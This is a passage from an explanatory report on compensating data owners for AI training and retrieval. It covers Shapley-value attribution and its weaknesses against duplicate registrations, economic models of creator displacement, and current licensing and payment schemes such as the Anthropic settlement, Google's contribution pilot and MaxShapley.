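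This formula is much easier to compute than the exact value, and a developer could estimate the averages from a sample of owners. It also makes sense for payments, since an owner earns more if they have more texts or if their useful texts are more unusual. But the formula is less suitable for dividing a pool than it first appears.

The main problem is that the formula assumes utility depends only on the mix of the data and not on the amount, so a thousand texts with the right mix would be as good as a trillion. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) gives a more realistic description, in which the value of pooled data comes from both its volume and its diversity, with diminishing returns. The assumption would also cause a problem for β. If a small representative sample is as good as the full corpus, a is effectively zero, so an indispensable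 developer would get almost all the revenue, leaving hardly any pool to divide.

The formula's terms, weighted by size, also average to zero across the population because the signal compares each owner with the average. The true Shapley values must add up to the whole utility (the efficiency property), so nearly all of that total must come from the part that the formula leaves out as an error.

Suppose a million owners have equal amounts of data and the total utility is 1. Half the owners have a signal of 0.05 and the other half have −0.05, so the formula gives them 0.72 and −0.72 millionths respectively. These values cancel out, so the part the formula omits must average one millionth per owner. If that part is the same for everyone, the true values are 1.72 and 0.28 millionths, and the less useful half should get 14% of the pool. A scheme that used the formula and replaced negative values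 with zero would pay that half nothing.

The theorem still holds, because the omitted part eventually becomes small compared with any one owner's term, as long as that owner's signal isn't zero. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/I and the value in proportion to (log I)/I, so the relative error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log I. Going from a thousand owners to a million halves the bound on the relative error, and halving it again would take a trillion owners.

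The slow decline also affects sampling. A creator's value is so small that an estimate can have a tiny absolute error and still be badly wrong in percentage terms. For permutation sampling, Tamine and colleagues' guarantee holds only with many more than I²/(log I)² random orders, a threshold of about 5 billion when I, the number of owners, is a million. They note that this is a worst-case figure, and the estimates in their test improved faster than it implies.

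That test used artificial data with 30 features and up to 3,500 owners of four types. Three approximations of the Shapley value came closer to the formula as the number of owners grew. The researchers chose a utility function that met their assumptions and an owner with a strong signal, and they didn't train a model. The results support the mathematics but provide little evidence about whether it describes a language model.

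The theorem also assumes that the surrounding owners are independent draws from one population and that none holds more than a fixed number of texts. On the web, sites copy one another and newspapers print the same agency reports. A few owners are also so large that their joining or leaving could affect the whole pool.

### The core and when a large owner would leave

Some participants may want to leave even if the division follows the Shapley value. Game theorists study this with the core, the set of divisions that pay out the full utility and give every coalition at least as much as it could earn alone. If a division is outside the core, some coalition could break away and make all its members better off.

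When the developer is indispensable, creators can't earn anything without it, so any group that breaks away must include the developer. The developer would join such a group to exclude creators who are paid more than their data adds. In the core, therefore, no group of creators can receive more than the utility lost by removing all their data. For a single creator, this limit is the leave-one-out score.

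The three-owner example fails this test. The Shapley value gives the developer, A and C a total of 80, but they could earn 90 without B and share the extra 10. In the core, A and B get nothing, C gets between 0 and 30, and the developer gets the rest. A and B could get more by merging, since the developer would then need their joint collection. Shapley describes a similar tactic in his glove market, where the owners of the more common glove might have two owners withdraw to raise the price.

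With many small, similar creators, the Shapley division is more stable. If utility grows as x^a and a is at most 1, creators' total share in the core can be as high as a. The Shapley value gives them a/(1 + a), which is always less. When a is 0.1, they get about 9%, below the limit of 10%, so the developer has no reason to drop any of them.

Competing developers make the core harder to satisfy. If a second developer could do the same job in the three-owner example, the group could lose any one of the two developers, A and B and still produce the full 90, so none of these four could hold on to a payment. C could claim at most 30, which leaves 60 that nobody can keep securely. The core is therefore empty, and any agreement would need contracts that stop people from leaving.

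A large owner compares its payment from the pool with what it could get in a separate deal. Let ℓ be the fraction of revenue that the developer would lose without the owner's data, and θ the part of that loss that the owner can win in negotiations. If the owner has no other offers, it does better outside the pool when

θ × ℓ > β × w

where w is its contribution weight. In the example, the developer would lose a third of its revenue without C. If they split that loss equally, C gets 16.7% of revenue from a separate deal. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the pool pays C 13%, so C should leave. A and B should stay, because a separate deal would pay them nothing while the other's copy is available.

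Owning a lot of data may not be enough to make leaving the pool worthwhile. Suppose a publisher owns 20% of the data, its texts resemble everyone else's, and a is 0.1. Removing its texts would reduce the developer's revenue by only 2.2%. A pool that pays by amount of data would give the publisher 1.8% of revenue, so the publisher would do better alone only if the developer paid it more than four fifths of that loss. Owners have the most reason to leave when the developer can't replace their data, as with the only publisher of a country's court decisions.

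An offer from a rival developer doesn't necessarily change this. The same texts can train any number of models, so an owner can stay in one developer's pool and license its work to another. The owner has a reason to leave only if the rival insists on exclusive rights and pays more than the owner would lose by giving up the pool and any other licences.

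## Economic models of how creators and developers would respond

If creators know how a pool calculates their weights, they may change what they register, share and make. The simplest trick is to register the same work twice.

### Copies under false names

In the example with two identical medical collections, registering A's texts again under a second name raises A's total from 30 to 40 and cuts B's to 20, although the model is no better.

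This happens because Shapley values are symmetric, meaning that owners whose data would make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares. The calculation includes three such medical owners. Each joins before the other two in a third of the orders, and whoever joins first adds the whole 60, so each gets 20. C, who holds the case law, still gets 30, so A's entire gain comes from B.

A second copy would take A to 45 and a third to 48. With more copies, A's total approaches 60, which is what A would get if B didn't exist. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this pattern holds whenever data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. The owner gains because one of several names is more likely to join early, when the data adds most. In their numerical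 example, a player adds 3 on average when joining first, 2 when joining second and 1 when joining last, so its Shapley value is 2. One copy changes the weights on these contributions from a third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises the player's total to 2.33.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in a digit-recognition experiment. One party supplied examples of 0 and 8, and the other supplied 2 and 8. As the second party registered up to four copies, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

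### Rules that resist copying

Han and colleagues show that some other rules take away the gain from copying. One is the Banzhaf value, which is an owner's average marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other owners:

Banzhaf(i) = [1 / 2^(n − 1)] × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so medium-sized coalitions count most because there are more of them. The Robust Shapley value, which Han and colleagues propose, keeps the usual formula but reduces the weight of small coalitions, which are the source of payments for copied data.

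Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, calculate ordinary Shapley values and then reduce them for owners whose data resembles other data in the market. The payment to owner i is

φ(i) × exp[ −λ × Σ similarity(i, j) ]

where the sum runs over the other owners, similarity goes from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is the natural logarithm of 2, each identical collection held under another name halves the payment.

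The table applies these rules to the three-owner example, assuming medical and legal texts have zero similarity. The arrows show what happens when A registers one copy.

| Rule | A's total | B | C | Left unpaid, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 → 40 | 30 → 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 30 → 30 | 30 → 15 | 30 | 0 → 15 |
| Robust Shapley value | 20 → 20 | 20 → 10 | 25 | 25 → 35 |
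| Similarity penalty | 15 → 10 | 15 → 5 | 30 | 30 → 45 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 30 | 60 |

All four alternatives keep symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity (Agarwal and colleagues' method does so approximately, because it estimates Shapley values by sampling). They give up efficiency, so part of the pool can go unpaid. If the developer keeps that money, it profits from every duplicate and has little reason to look for them. Scaling the payments up to spend the whole pool can bring back the incentive to copy. With this scaling, A would get 36 under the Banzhaf value after copying, up from 30.

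Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can pay out everything and also resist copying when sellers are anonymous. If A and B own identical collections and share a pool of 60, each gets 30. When a third identical collection appears under a new name, the pool's operator can't tell whether it belongs to A, B or a newcomer. To make copying unprofitable, the operator would have to pay no more than 30 in total to any two of the three names, since both might belong to the same owner. All three together could then get no more than 45, leaving at least 15 unpaid.

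Identity checks are therefore valuable. If they show that two names belong to A, the pool can treat them as one owner and use the ordinary Shapley value. But A could still register the copy through a relative or a shell company, so the checks would have to establish who benefits from each account.

Even if a rule makes copying unprofitable, a publisher might still copy to hurt a rival. Under the similarity penalty, A's copy costs A 5 and B 10. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, raise this objection and propose a different remedy. They change how the calculation simulates a seller's absence, drawing on the distinction in causal research between observing a value and setting it by intervention. They prove that the resulting payments are robust to copying, and illustrate the method on wind-power forecasts. However, their market is for regression,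 where each seller supplies a separate column of numbers that the finished model uses for every prediction. A language model has no separate input for each author, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

### Altered copies, split catalogues and AI-made works

A creator who expects a check for duplicates can alter the copy. Han and colleagues show that small changes bring little extra money. With k altered copies, the extra gain is at most (k + 1) × ε, where ε is the most an altered copy can add to a coalition that already has another version. A rule that resists exact copies therefore resists altered ones almost as well. The similarity penalty is less secure because it depends on how similarity is measured. A translation or thorough paraphrase might share few words with the original but teach the model much the same things. Two reporters who independently covered the same trial could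 also both lose money for writing similar articles.

An owner can earn more by splitting its data, even without copying any of it. Suppose A holds the English versions of a set of treaties, B holds the French versions, and a translation model worth 60 needs both. Under the Shapley value, each gets 30. If A divides its collection between two companies and the model needs both parts, each of the three owners gets 20, so A's companies get 40 together. The Banzhaf value would leave A's total at 30, because it satisfies a condition called 2-efficiency, under which two players who merge get exactly the sum of their separate payments. But B's payment would fall to 15, and the remaining 15 would go unpaid.

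For the same reason, owners who share a fixed pool usually have no reason to merge. If three owners have identical collections, two of them get a total of 40 if they stay separate and 30 if they merge. But merging gives creators more bargaining power with the developer, so a collecting society might negotiate β for all its members together and count them separately when it divides the money.

Generative models make it cheap to produce many works. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* warns that payments by volume could encourage creators to submit AI-made works in bulk unless the platform can detect them. This resembles streaming fraud, but it inflates the number of works instead of the number of plays. Shapley weights would give nothing to generated text that adds no value to any coalition, but they would reward generated text that does. If a newcomer used an existing model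 to write medical texts as informative as A's and B's, the three would get 20 each. The newcomer would be paid for knowledge that the existing model probably learned from people like A and B.

The developer could stop this by including everything the older model can write in the baseline, so that owners earn only for what they add to it. But that could also cut the payments to A and B, whose texts the older model had already learned from. The developer could tell the two cases apart if the people submitting texts kept honest records of how each one was made.

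### A model in which payment displaces the weaker creator

Developers and platforms would respond to a payment rule too. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' works alongside an AI trained on them, as the picture libraries Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. In this model, paying creators for training data makes them richer but leaves them with fewer customers.

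The model has two creators, H with higher-quality work and L with lower-quality work, at opposite ends of a line of tastes. Customers are spread evenly along the line and value a work less the further it is from their own taste. The AI can match any taste exactly, but its quality is the average of the two creators' quality, plus whatever quality it has without their data. The platform sets one price for both creators' works and another for AI-made works. Creators receive a fixed share of their own sales and bear a cost to stay on the platform. If they leave, the platform loses their training data.

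Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. Without payment, creators must let the AI train on their work to sell on the platform, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. With payment, creators can opt out of training, and the platform divides a share of the AI revenue equally among those who stay in.

The table puts dollar amounts on an example from the paper, with 1,000 customers who each buy at most one work. A work that perfectly matches a customer's taste is worth $70 to them if it comes from creator H and $40 if it comes from creator L. A mismatch can reduce that value by up to $100. An AI-made work is worth $55 to every customer. Creators receive 30% of revenue, and staying costs L about $520 and H about $900.

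| | Before the AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' works | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI-made works | – | $55 | $55 |
| L's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| H's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| L's income after costs | $520 | $0 | $7,120 |
| H's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,770 | $8,140 |
| Platform's profit | $10,590 | $42,890 | $38,890 |
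| Consumer surplus | $9,810 | $6,210 | $280 |
| Total surplus | $23,520 | $51,870 | $54,430 |

Without payment, L will stay only if its sales cover the cost of staying. The platform would like to move more customers to the AI, where it keeps the whole $55, but it needs L's data, so it prices creators' works just low enough for L to break even. With payment, L receives about $7,600 from the AI and no longer needs any sales. The platform can then raise the price of creators' works to $62.50, which is more than L's work is worth to anyone. L then sells nothing and only supplies data, while the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

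Consumer surplus, the difference between what works are worth to customers and what they pay, almost disappears. The AI's price equals the most its customers would pay, and H's remaining customers pay much more than before. Total surplus, which also includes the platform's profit and the creators' incomes, still rises because more people get something that suits them. Of H's 349 customers in the regime without payment, about 200 got less than $55 of value from H's work, so the AI serves them better. L's former customers also get a more valuable product. These gains exceed the loss from pushing away about 75 people who valued H's work at more than $55.

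The platform loses $4,000 in this example, so it wouldn't choose to pay. It would pay voluntarily only if L's cost of staying rose above about $850, because it would then have to keep creators' works very cheap to prevent L from leaving. As the AI improves, the platform raises its price whether or not it pays creators, but creators' sales change only if it pays. H then loses customers too, and once the AI's quality reaches H's $70, neither creator sells anything, though both earn more from their data than before.

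Displacement depends on the AI being easy to use. If customers would pay more than about $36 to avoid the effort of prompting, the platform would again set prices at which L makes some sales.

### Payment weighted by contribution

Luo and colleagues also replace the equal split with payments in proportion to how much each creator's data adds to the AI's quality. In the example, L and H would divide the AI money 4 to 7, so L's share would fall from about $7,630 to $5,550 and H's would rise to about $9,710. Prices, sales, the platform's profit and consumer surplus would stay the same, so better weights wouldn't bring back L's customers.

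Each split matches the Shapley value for a different utility function. If utility is the AI's quality, each creator adds a fixed amount, and the weights are in the ratio 4 to 7. If utility is AI revenue at the prices in the table, neither creator's data earns anything without the other's, so the weights are equal.

Weighted payments could also drive out a creator whose data adds little to quality. In the example, L would cover its costs until its data became about a tenth as effective as H's for improving the AI. Below that point, L would leave if prices didn't change, but an equal split would keep it on the platform.

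### Why a frontier developer is in a different position

The platform displaces L by raising the price of L's work. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this because it doesn't set the price of novels or newspaper subscriptions. A company that sells creators' works and trains a model on them could, but it would have less power over prices if creators could sell elsewhere.

In the model, every creator is also hard to replace. If L leaves, the AI gets worse and its output no longer matches every taste. A frontier developer with millions of sources would lose little without one author's books, so it has no reason to protect that author's sales even when it pays nothing. The result that payment *increases* displacement depends on the developer having limited displacement before it paid.

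Creators also can't easily withdraw their data once a model has been trained on it. Luo and colleagues assume that departing creators do withdraw their data, which fits renewable licences or a platform that depends on new work. They acknowledge that the effect may be weaker where a platform has permanent rights. They also assume that the AI earns nothing without the creators' data, but a developer could still train a frontier model on public-domain texts and licensed archives.

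The distinction between income and demand does seem to carry over. A pool can compensate illustrators for lost commissions without bringing any back, so a government that wants people to keep buying human work would need another policy.

### When creators agree to share

Luo and colleagues take the quality of each creator's work as fixed. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) let creators choose how much effort to put into new work and whether to share it with the platform's AI. Creators compete with one another and with the AI for users' attention, and each receives attention in proportion to quality. The platform pays a fraction β of its AI revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to the quality they contribute.

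For a given body of work, creator i does best to share everything if

β > x_i / (X + α × quality that others share)

and to share nothing if β is lower. Here x_i is the quality of the creator's own work, X is the total quality of all creators' work, and α measures how well the AI turns shared work into quality of its own. A creator who shares makes the AI a stronger competitor. A large creator bears much of that loss personally and therefore needs a higher β, while a small creator mostly takes attention from other people. Suppose α is 0.5 and everyone else shares. A creator with 20% of the total quality would join for a pool share above about 14%, and one with 1% would join for anything above 0.7%.

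Keinan and Ben-Porat compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Under their formulas, with 100 identical creators and α at 0.5, a pool share of 10% is enough for all of them to join. But each then earns 30% less, before any change in effort, than if all of them had refused. Creators may join a pool only to avoid losing to an AI that others have already trained, so their agreement is weak evidence that the pool pays fairly.

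Low payments also discourage new work. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that identical creators produce more as the pool share rises. With the traffic and cost values from their simulations, the 100 creators would produce about 40% less at a pool share of 10% than if nobody shared their content, and about 23% less at 50%. Output would recover completely only if the platform gave up all its AI revenue.

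The platform may have its own reason to pay more than the minimum, since the model assumes that users come to the site for human work. A weak AI earns too little for this to matter, so the platform pays just enough to get the data. For a stronger AI, with α at 2, the platform's best pool share is about 30% if there are many identical creators. Even then, the creators would produce roughly 60% less than if nobody shared. A chatbot developer has less reason to pay extra, because its users come for the AI and it can train on work that people publish elsewhere.

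### Rewards for new work without detecting AI

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* models a platform that can't tell AI output from human work, where creators can use AI for free. The AI's output is random but favours some styles over others. If most creators use AI, those styles flood the platform, while customers with other tastes find too little.

The proposed remedy is a fixed bonus for every work that earns at least a set amount. Suppose an AI-made work earns $10 on average. A handmade work in a neglected style earns $15 but costs $8 to make, leaving $7, so its creator would use AI. A $4 bonus for works that earn at least $15 raises the profit from the handmade work to $11. If one AI-made work in ten also qualifies by luck, using AI earns $10.40 on average, so working by hand is more profitable. As more creators switch, revenue in the neglected style falls until the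 two methods are equally profitable.

The paper finds that such a scheme can increase valuable human work and the platform's profit while leaving cleaner data for future models. The scheme is much simpler than data attribution, but it rewards what sells on the platform rather than what trains a model well. A specialised textbook with few readers might get no bonus, even if it greatly improved a medical AI assistant.

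The model also lets each creator make only one work, so it doesn't account for spam. A spammer who generated 10,000 works with AI for free could collect the bonus on the 1,000 that happened to qualify. A real platform would need to limit uploads or charge for each one, and to stop people from opening extra accounts.

### What would test these models

The three models make different assumptions about new work:

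| Model | What creators choose | Effect of payment on new work |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Whether to stay and supply data | None, because quality is fixed |
| Keinan and Ben-Porat | Effort, and whether to share | A larger pool share brings more |
| *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* | Making a work by hand or with AI | A bonus brings more handmade work in neglected styles |

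Luo and colleagues leave open how payment would affect future work in their setting. The illustrator L might keep making pictures to sell as data, or might stop because nobody buys them. Which happens probably depends on whether the pool pays for new contributions or keeps paying for old ones. If payments arrive whether or not an illustrator draws anything this year, they give no direct reason to draw.

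A picture library could test much of this by introducing payments in some categories before others. If Luo and colleagues are right, the library would raise the prices of human-made pictures in the categories where it pays for data, and the weakest sellers would lose sales but stay. If Keinan and Ben-Porat are right, the largest contributors would be the most likely to opt out, and a higher pool share would bring in more and better new pictures. Researchers would also need to track contributors on other sites, since someone who uploads more to the paying library may be uploading less elsewhere.

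The bonus scheme would need a sample of works of known origin, such as photographs whose creators had kept the camera files. Otherwise, a rise in unusual pictures could just mean that people had found better prompts. An audit for copying could compare registrations before and after payments began and check who owned the accounts with similar works.

None of these tests would settle how authors respond to payments from a frontier developer, where one person's work has almost no effect on the model. To study this, researchers could compare similar groups of writers who join a pool at different times and count what they publish afterwards.

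## Payment schemes now operating in the AI industry

AI companies already pay some of the people whose work they use. The table lists some of the best-known schemes and what each one counts.

| Scheme | What counts towards a payment | Share or sum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic authors' settlement | Each claimed book, equally | $1.5 billion, once |
| Shutterstock contributor fund | The contributor's part of the licensed data | Undisclosed |
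| Adobe Firefly bonus | Approved images and their past sales | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's licence with News Corp | Nothing: the fee is fixed | $250 million over five years |
| STIM's music licence | Influence of training music on outputs, traced by software | Fees plus a share of revenue |
| Google's AI contribution pilot | Google's judgment that a page shaped an answer | Undisclosed |
| ProRata | A proprietary attribution score | 50% of revenue |
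| Perplexity's Comet Plus | Visits, citations and use by AI agents | 80% of subscription revenue |

Only STIM, Google and ProRata use some estimate of contribution, and all three rely on proprietary methods.

### A flat sum for each book

A $1.5 billion settlement with authors ended *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge gave it final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The settlement pays the same amount for every claimed book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who arrives at $3,127 per book by subtracting about $122 million for lawyers and administration and dividing the rest by 440,490 claimed works.

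Money from Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright payout began to reach authors in the week of November 23, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). The first instalment is about $2,204 per book. It would total about $970 million if it covered every claimed book, but books whose owners disagree about the split have to wait. By default, the author and the publisher of a traditionally published book get half each. Self-published authors who own their rights receive the full amount. Anthropic's stock market listing made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

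This pool gives every book equal weight, so each payment depends on how many other people claim. The Authors Guild reported that in March 2026 owners had claimed 264,809 of the 482,460 listed books, which would have paid about $4,876 per claimed book. Many more claims arrived just before the deadline, which cut the payment per book by more than a third.

The court noted that $3,000 per book is four times copyright law's minimum damages of $750 per work, while authors who thought the settlement too small pointed to the maximum of $150,000. Neither limit is based on Anthropic's revenue or on what a model learned from a particular book.

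Anthropic has stated that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of its commercially released models. If so, the null player axiom would give these copies nothing, and the settlement compensates authors only for the copying. It covers copying up to August 25, 2025. The $3,127 doesn't buy a licence, since authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models write and over anything the company does later.

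### Licences for pictures, news and music

Picture libraries come closer to revenue sharing, because they sell training data in bulk and have a list of everyone who supplied it. Shutterstock set up its contributor fund in 2022, when it was licensing data to OpenAI. The fund pays contributors from the revenue on such licences, in proportion to their share of the licensed data. Adobe paid its first bonus in 2023 to contributors whose pictures it had used to train its Firefly image models. It based each bonus on how many approved images the contributor had submitted and how many licences for those images had been sold over a year.

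Under Shutterstock's rule, a thousand near-identical photographs of sunsets earn as much as a thousand photographs of different subjects. Adobe's sales count gives some indication of quality, but it measures what human customers wanted to buy. A dull photograph of a car's wiring might sell only twice, yet an image model could learn something from it that it learns from no other picture. But contributors can understand both rules, and neither requires the company to retrain a model.

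Some image companies say they pay data owners according to how much the owners' pictures influenced each output. Bria, which trains image models on licensed pictures, advertises such payments, but Shi and colleagues list it among the licensing platforms whose allocation rules are opaque. They add that AI creator platforms generally don't disclose their profit-sharing algorithms, and that this discourages good contributors from joining.

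Large publishers mostly negotiate fixed fees, which avoids the need for contribution weights. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) summarises a list of deals kept by Rob Kelly, a media analyst. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* made a $100 million deal with Google before it sued OpenAI. Kelly points out that such fees are almost pure profit, since the publisher has already paid for the articles. A publisher may therefore accept much less than its archive is worth to the developer.

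These deals fit the earlier calculation of when a large owner would leave a pool. A company with lawyers and a well-known archive can bargain for itself, but negotiating with a small site would cost a developer more than the site's data is worth.

In music, the largest record companies moved from lawsuits to licences in late 2025. Universal Music settled with Udio, which generates songs from prompts, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its competitor Suno. The companies announced licensed services but did not publish how they would divide the money among musicians. Collecting societies, which license music for many songwriters at once, have been more open about the share of income that creators should receive. GEMA, the German society, proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay 30% of their net income.

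STIM, the Swedish music rights society, launched a collective licence for AI companies in September 2025. It combines licence fees with a share of revenue and requires the AI company to use software from Sureel, a start-up, that traces generated songs back to the training music. Musical AI, another start-up, sells a similar service. Attribution of this kind is the closest the music industry has come to contribution weights. Before relying on the scores, songwriters would want to see them compared with what happens when a model is retrained without some of the music. In published experiments on piano music, the better research methods reached correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4 with retraining results.

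### Payment when a model uses a page in an answer

In 2024, the vast majority of announced licensing deals included training. By September 2026, Kelly counted training as the main emphasis in only about 40% to 50% of deals, and payment for retrieval was catching up.

Google's pilot is the most interesting of the retrieval schemes because it pays for something like contribution. A page earns money when it "contributes significantly" to a response in the Gemini app, AI Overviews or AI Mode. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's help document, which limits payment to pages used at the stage when they can influence what the model writes. Pages that only confirm a fact afterwards, or that Google adds as links to a finished answer, earn nothing.

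This rule excludes pages that are visibly credited, and it can break the symmetry axiom. Suppose two newspapers report the same court ruling in the same detail. If Google's model writes its answer from one report and checks it against the other, only one newspaper qualifies. Under the Shapley value, both would receive the same payment, because either report could have supplied the information for the answer.

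About 100 sites receive money from the pilot. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, passes on figures from The Information, a technology news site:

- One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year.
- A later entrant has received about $50,000 to $60,000 so far.
- Several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months.

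Several of the small and midsize sites receive payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Sites about niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. A Shapley rule would produce the same pattern, because few other pages could replace those on niche sites, but differences in traffic could also explain it.

Publishers can't tell which explanation is right because they see a monthly total that rises and falls for no stated reason. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, quote a description of the scheme as "quite black box" and report that critics call it a legal fig leaf. Google describes the scheme as an early pilot to learn how best to reward good content. Several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer.

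Google also pays publishers outside the pilot. Erickson writes in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that the company pays more than 5,500 European publications for displaying their press content in Search, including in its AI features. Its News AI pilot covers more than 200 publications, and Google buys specialised material that isn't public, such as creative and educational content.

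ProRata, a start-up with its own answer engine called Gist, promises to split revenue 50/50 with its sources as a group, which sets β at 50%. A proprietary score divides the sources' half among them. In June 2026, five major publishers joined the rollout of a search bar that answers questions and carries ads on their own sites, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Tap 'Q&A Economy,' Deploy Ad-Supported Answer Engines* (2026). But as far as Kelly knew in September, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money. If ProRata's revenue is very small, half of it may be worth less than a tiny fraction of Google's.

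Perplexity, another answer engine, offered publishers part of its advertising revenue in 2024. In August 2025, it announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription that gives publishers 80% of the revenue, with an initial pool of $42.5 million. Payments depend on people's visits to a site, citations in answers, and uses of the site by AI agents acting for someone. The publishers' share is much larger than the share of Premium revenue that YouTube pays creators, but it applies to only one small product. A citation also counts the same whether the article supplied the whole answer or a passing detail.

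Larger companies are also building marketplaces. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, lets sites charge AI companies each time their programs copy a page. In 2026, Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set terms for using their content in AI products. Yahoo has become the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses publishers' content for AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

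Prices can be as low as $0.001 per page, while direct deals pay up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest publishing groups (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At $0.001 per page, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to earn $50 million.

### Why retrieval is easier to measure

A company that runs an answer engine knows exactly which documents were in the prompt, and there are usually only a few. To find out what an article contributed, the company can remove it from the prompt and have the model answer again, without retraining. Six documents have 64 possible subsets, so an exact Shapley calculation needs 64 short answers instead of 64 separately trained models.

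The company also knows when the user asked the question and may know how much revenue the answer brought in. It can identify the publisher from the web address, unless the page is a copy.

But someone still has to judge how good each answer is. Generating 64 answers for every question would also be very wasteful at the scale of a search engine, especially if the page earns a tenth of a cent, so researchers have built methods for this case that need less computation.

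### MaxShapley

In *MaxShapley* (2025), Patel, Zhou and Fanti avoid rewriting the answer at all. An AI model breaks the finished answer into key points, then scores how well each source supports each point. The utility of a coalition S is

U(S) = Σ w_j × (the highest support score that any source in S has for point j)

where w_j is the weight of key point j. Sources therefore add to each other when they cover different points and compete when they cover the same one.

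Because the Shapley value is linear, the calculation can treat each key point separately. It sorts the sources by score, cuts the highest score into slices, and divides each slice equally among the sources whose scores reach it. This gives the exact Shapley value for this utility function.

Suppose an answer names the winner of a local election and gives the turnout. Newspapers A and B both score 0.9 for the winner. Newspaper C scores only 0.3 for the winner but is the only source for the turnout, with 0.8. On the first point, all three share the slice from 0 to 0.3, which gives them 0.1 each. A and B share the slice from 0.3 to 0.9, which gives them another 0.3 each. With equal weights on the two points, the result is:

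| Source | Winner | Turnout | Shapley value | Share of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 23.5% |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 23.5% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 53% |

C earns most because nobody else had the turnout. A payment per citation would give each newspaper a third.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public collections, with six candidate sources for each question. Two people marked which sources were relevant. On one collection, MuSiQUE, MaxShapley scored 0.88 for agreement with these labels, where 1 is perfect, and used 5.4% of the tokens needed to calculate Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP, a general method for approximating Shapley values, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well.

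The 0.88 measures whether the method ranks the relevant sources at the top. If two of the six sources are relevant, the method scores 1 for putting both in the top two and 1/3 for putting only one there. The score is useful for checking citations, but it doesn't test the sizes of the payments. MaxShapley's ranking also correlated strongly with exact Shapley values on two of the collections, but only moderately on the third, MS MARCO, where even people sometimes found the source texts confusing.

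The exact values are also an unreliable standard because they depend on an AI model's grades for whole answers. The model gave average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that human readers found equivalent. MaxShapley is more stable because it uses the model only for narrow questions about one source and one point. Its results can still depend on the order of the documents. In one test, placing the relevant sources first raised agreement by 0.12, so the researchers shuffle the order each time.

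MaxShapley measures how well a source supports an answer, which isn't quite the same as how much the source influenced it. If the model already knew from training who won the election, A and B would still get full credit for the first point. Google's rule against paying for confirmation is meant to avoid this, but readers may value an answer more when several newspapers confirm it. Patel and colleagues suggest developing a version that rewards corroboration in future work.

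Copies are also still profitable. If A put the same article on a second site and the search engine retrieved both, A's credit for naming the winner would rise from 0.4 to 0.55, with most of the increase coming from B's credit. A search engine can remove exact duplicates before writing the answer, but rewritten copies are harder to detect.

### Cluster Shapley

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) presents a method called Cluster Shapley that still rewrites answers, but less often. It converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups documents with similar embeddings. It then calculates Shapley values for the groups and splits each group's value equally among its documents. For eight documents, the exact calculation needs 255 summaries, but if they fall into four groups, Cluster Shapley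 needs only 15.

The company can choose how similar documents must be to share a group. Grouping documents more loosely saves computation, but the company then pays the same amount for documents that may differ in value. For example, two reviews of a wireless controller might be almost identical, except that one mentions that the battery fails after a month. If the reviews share a group, both reviewers are paid the same.

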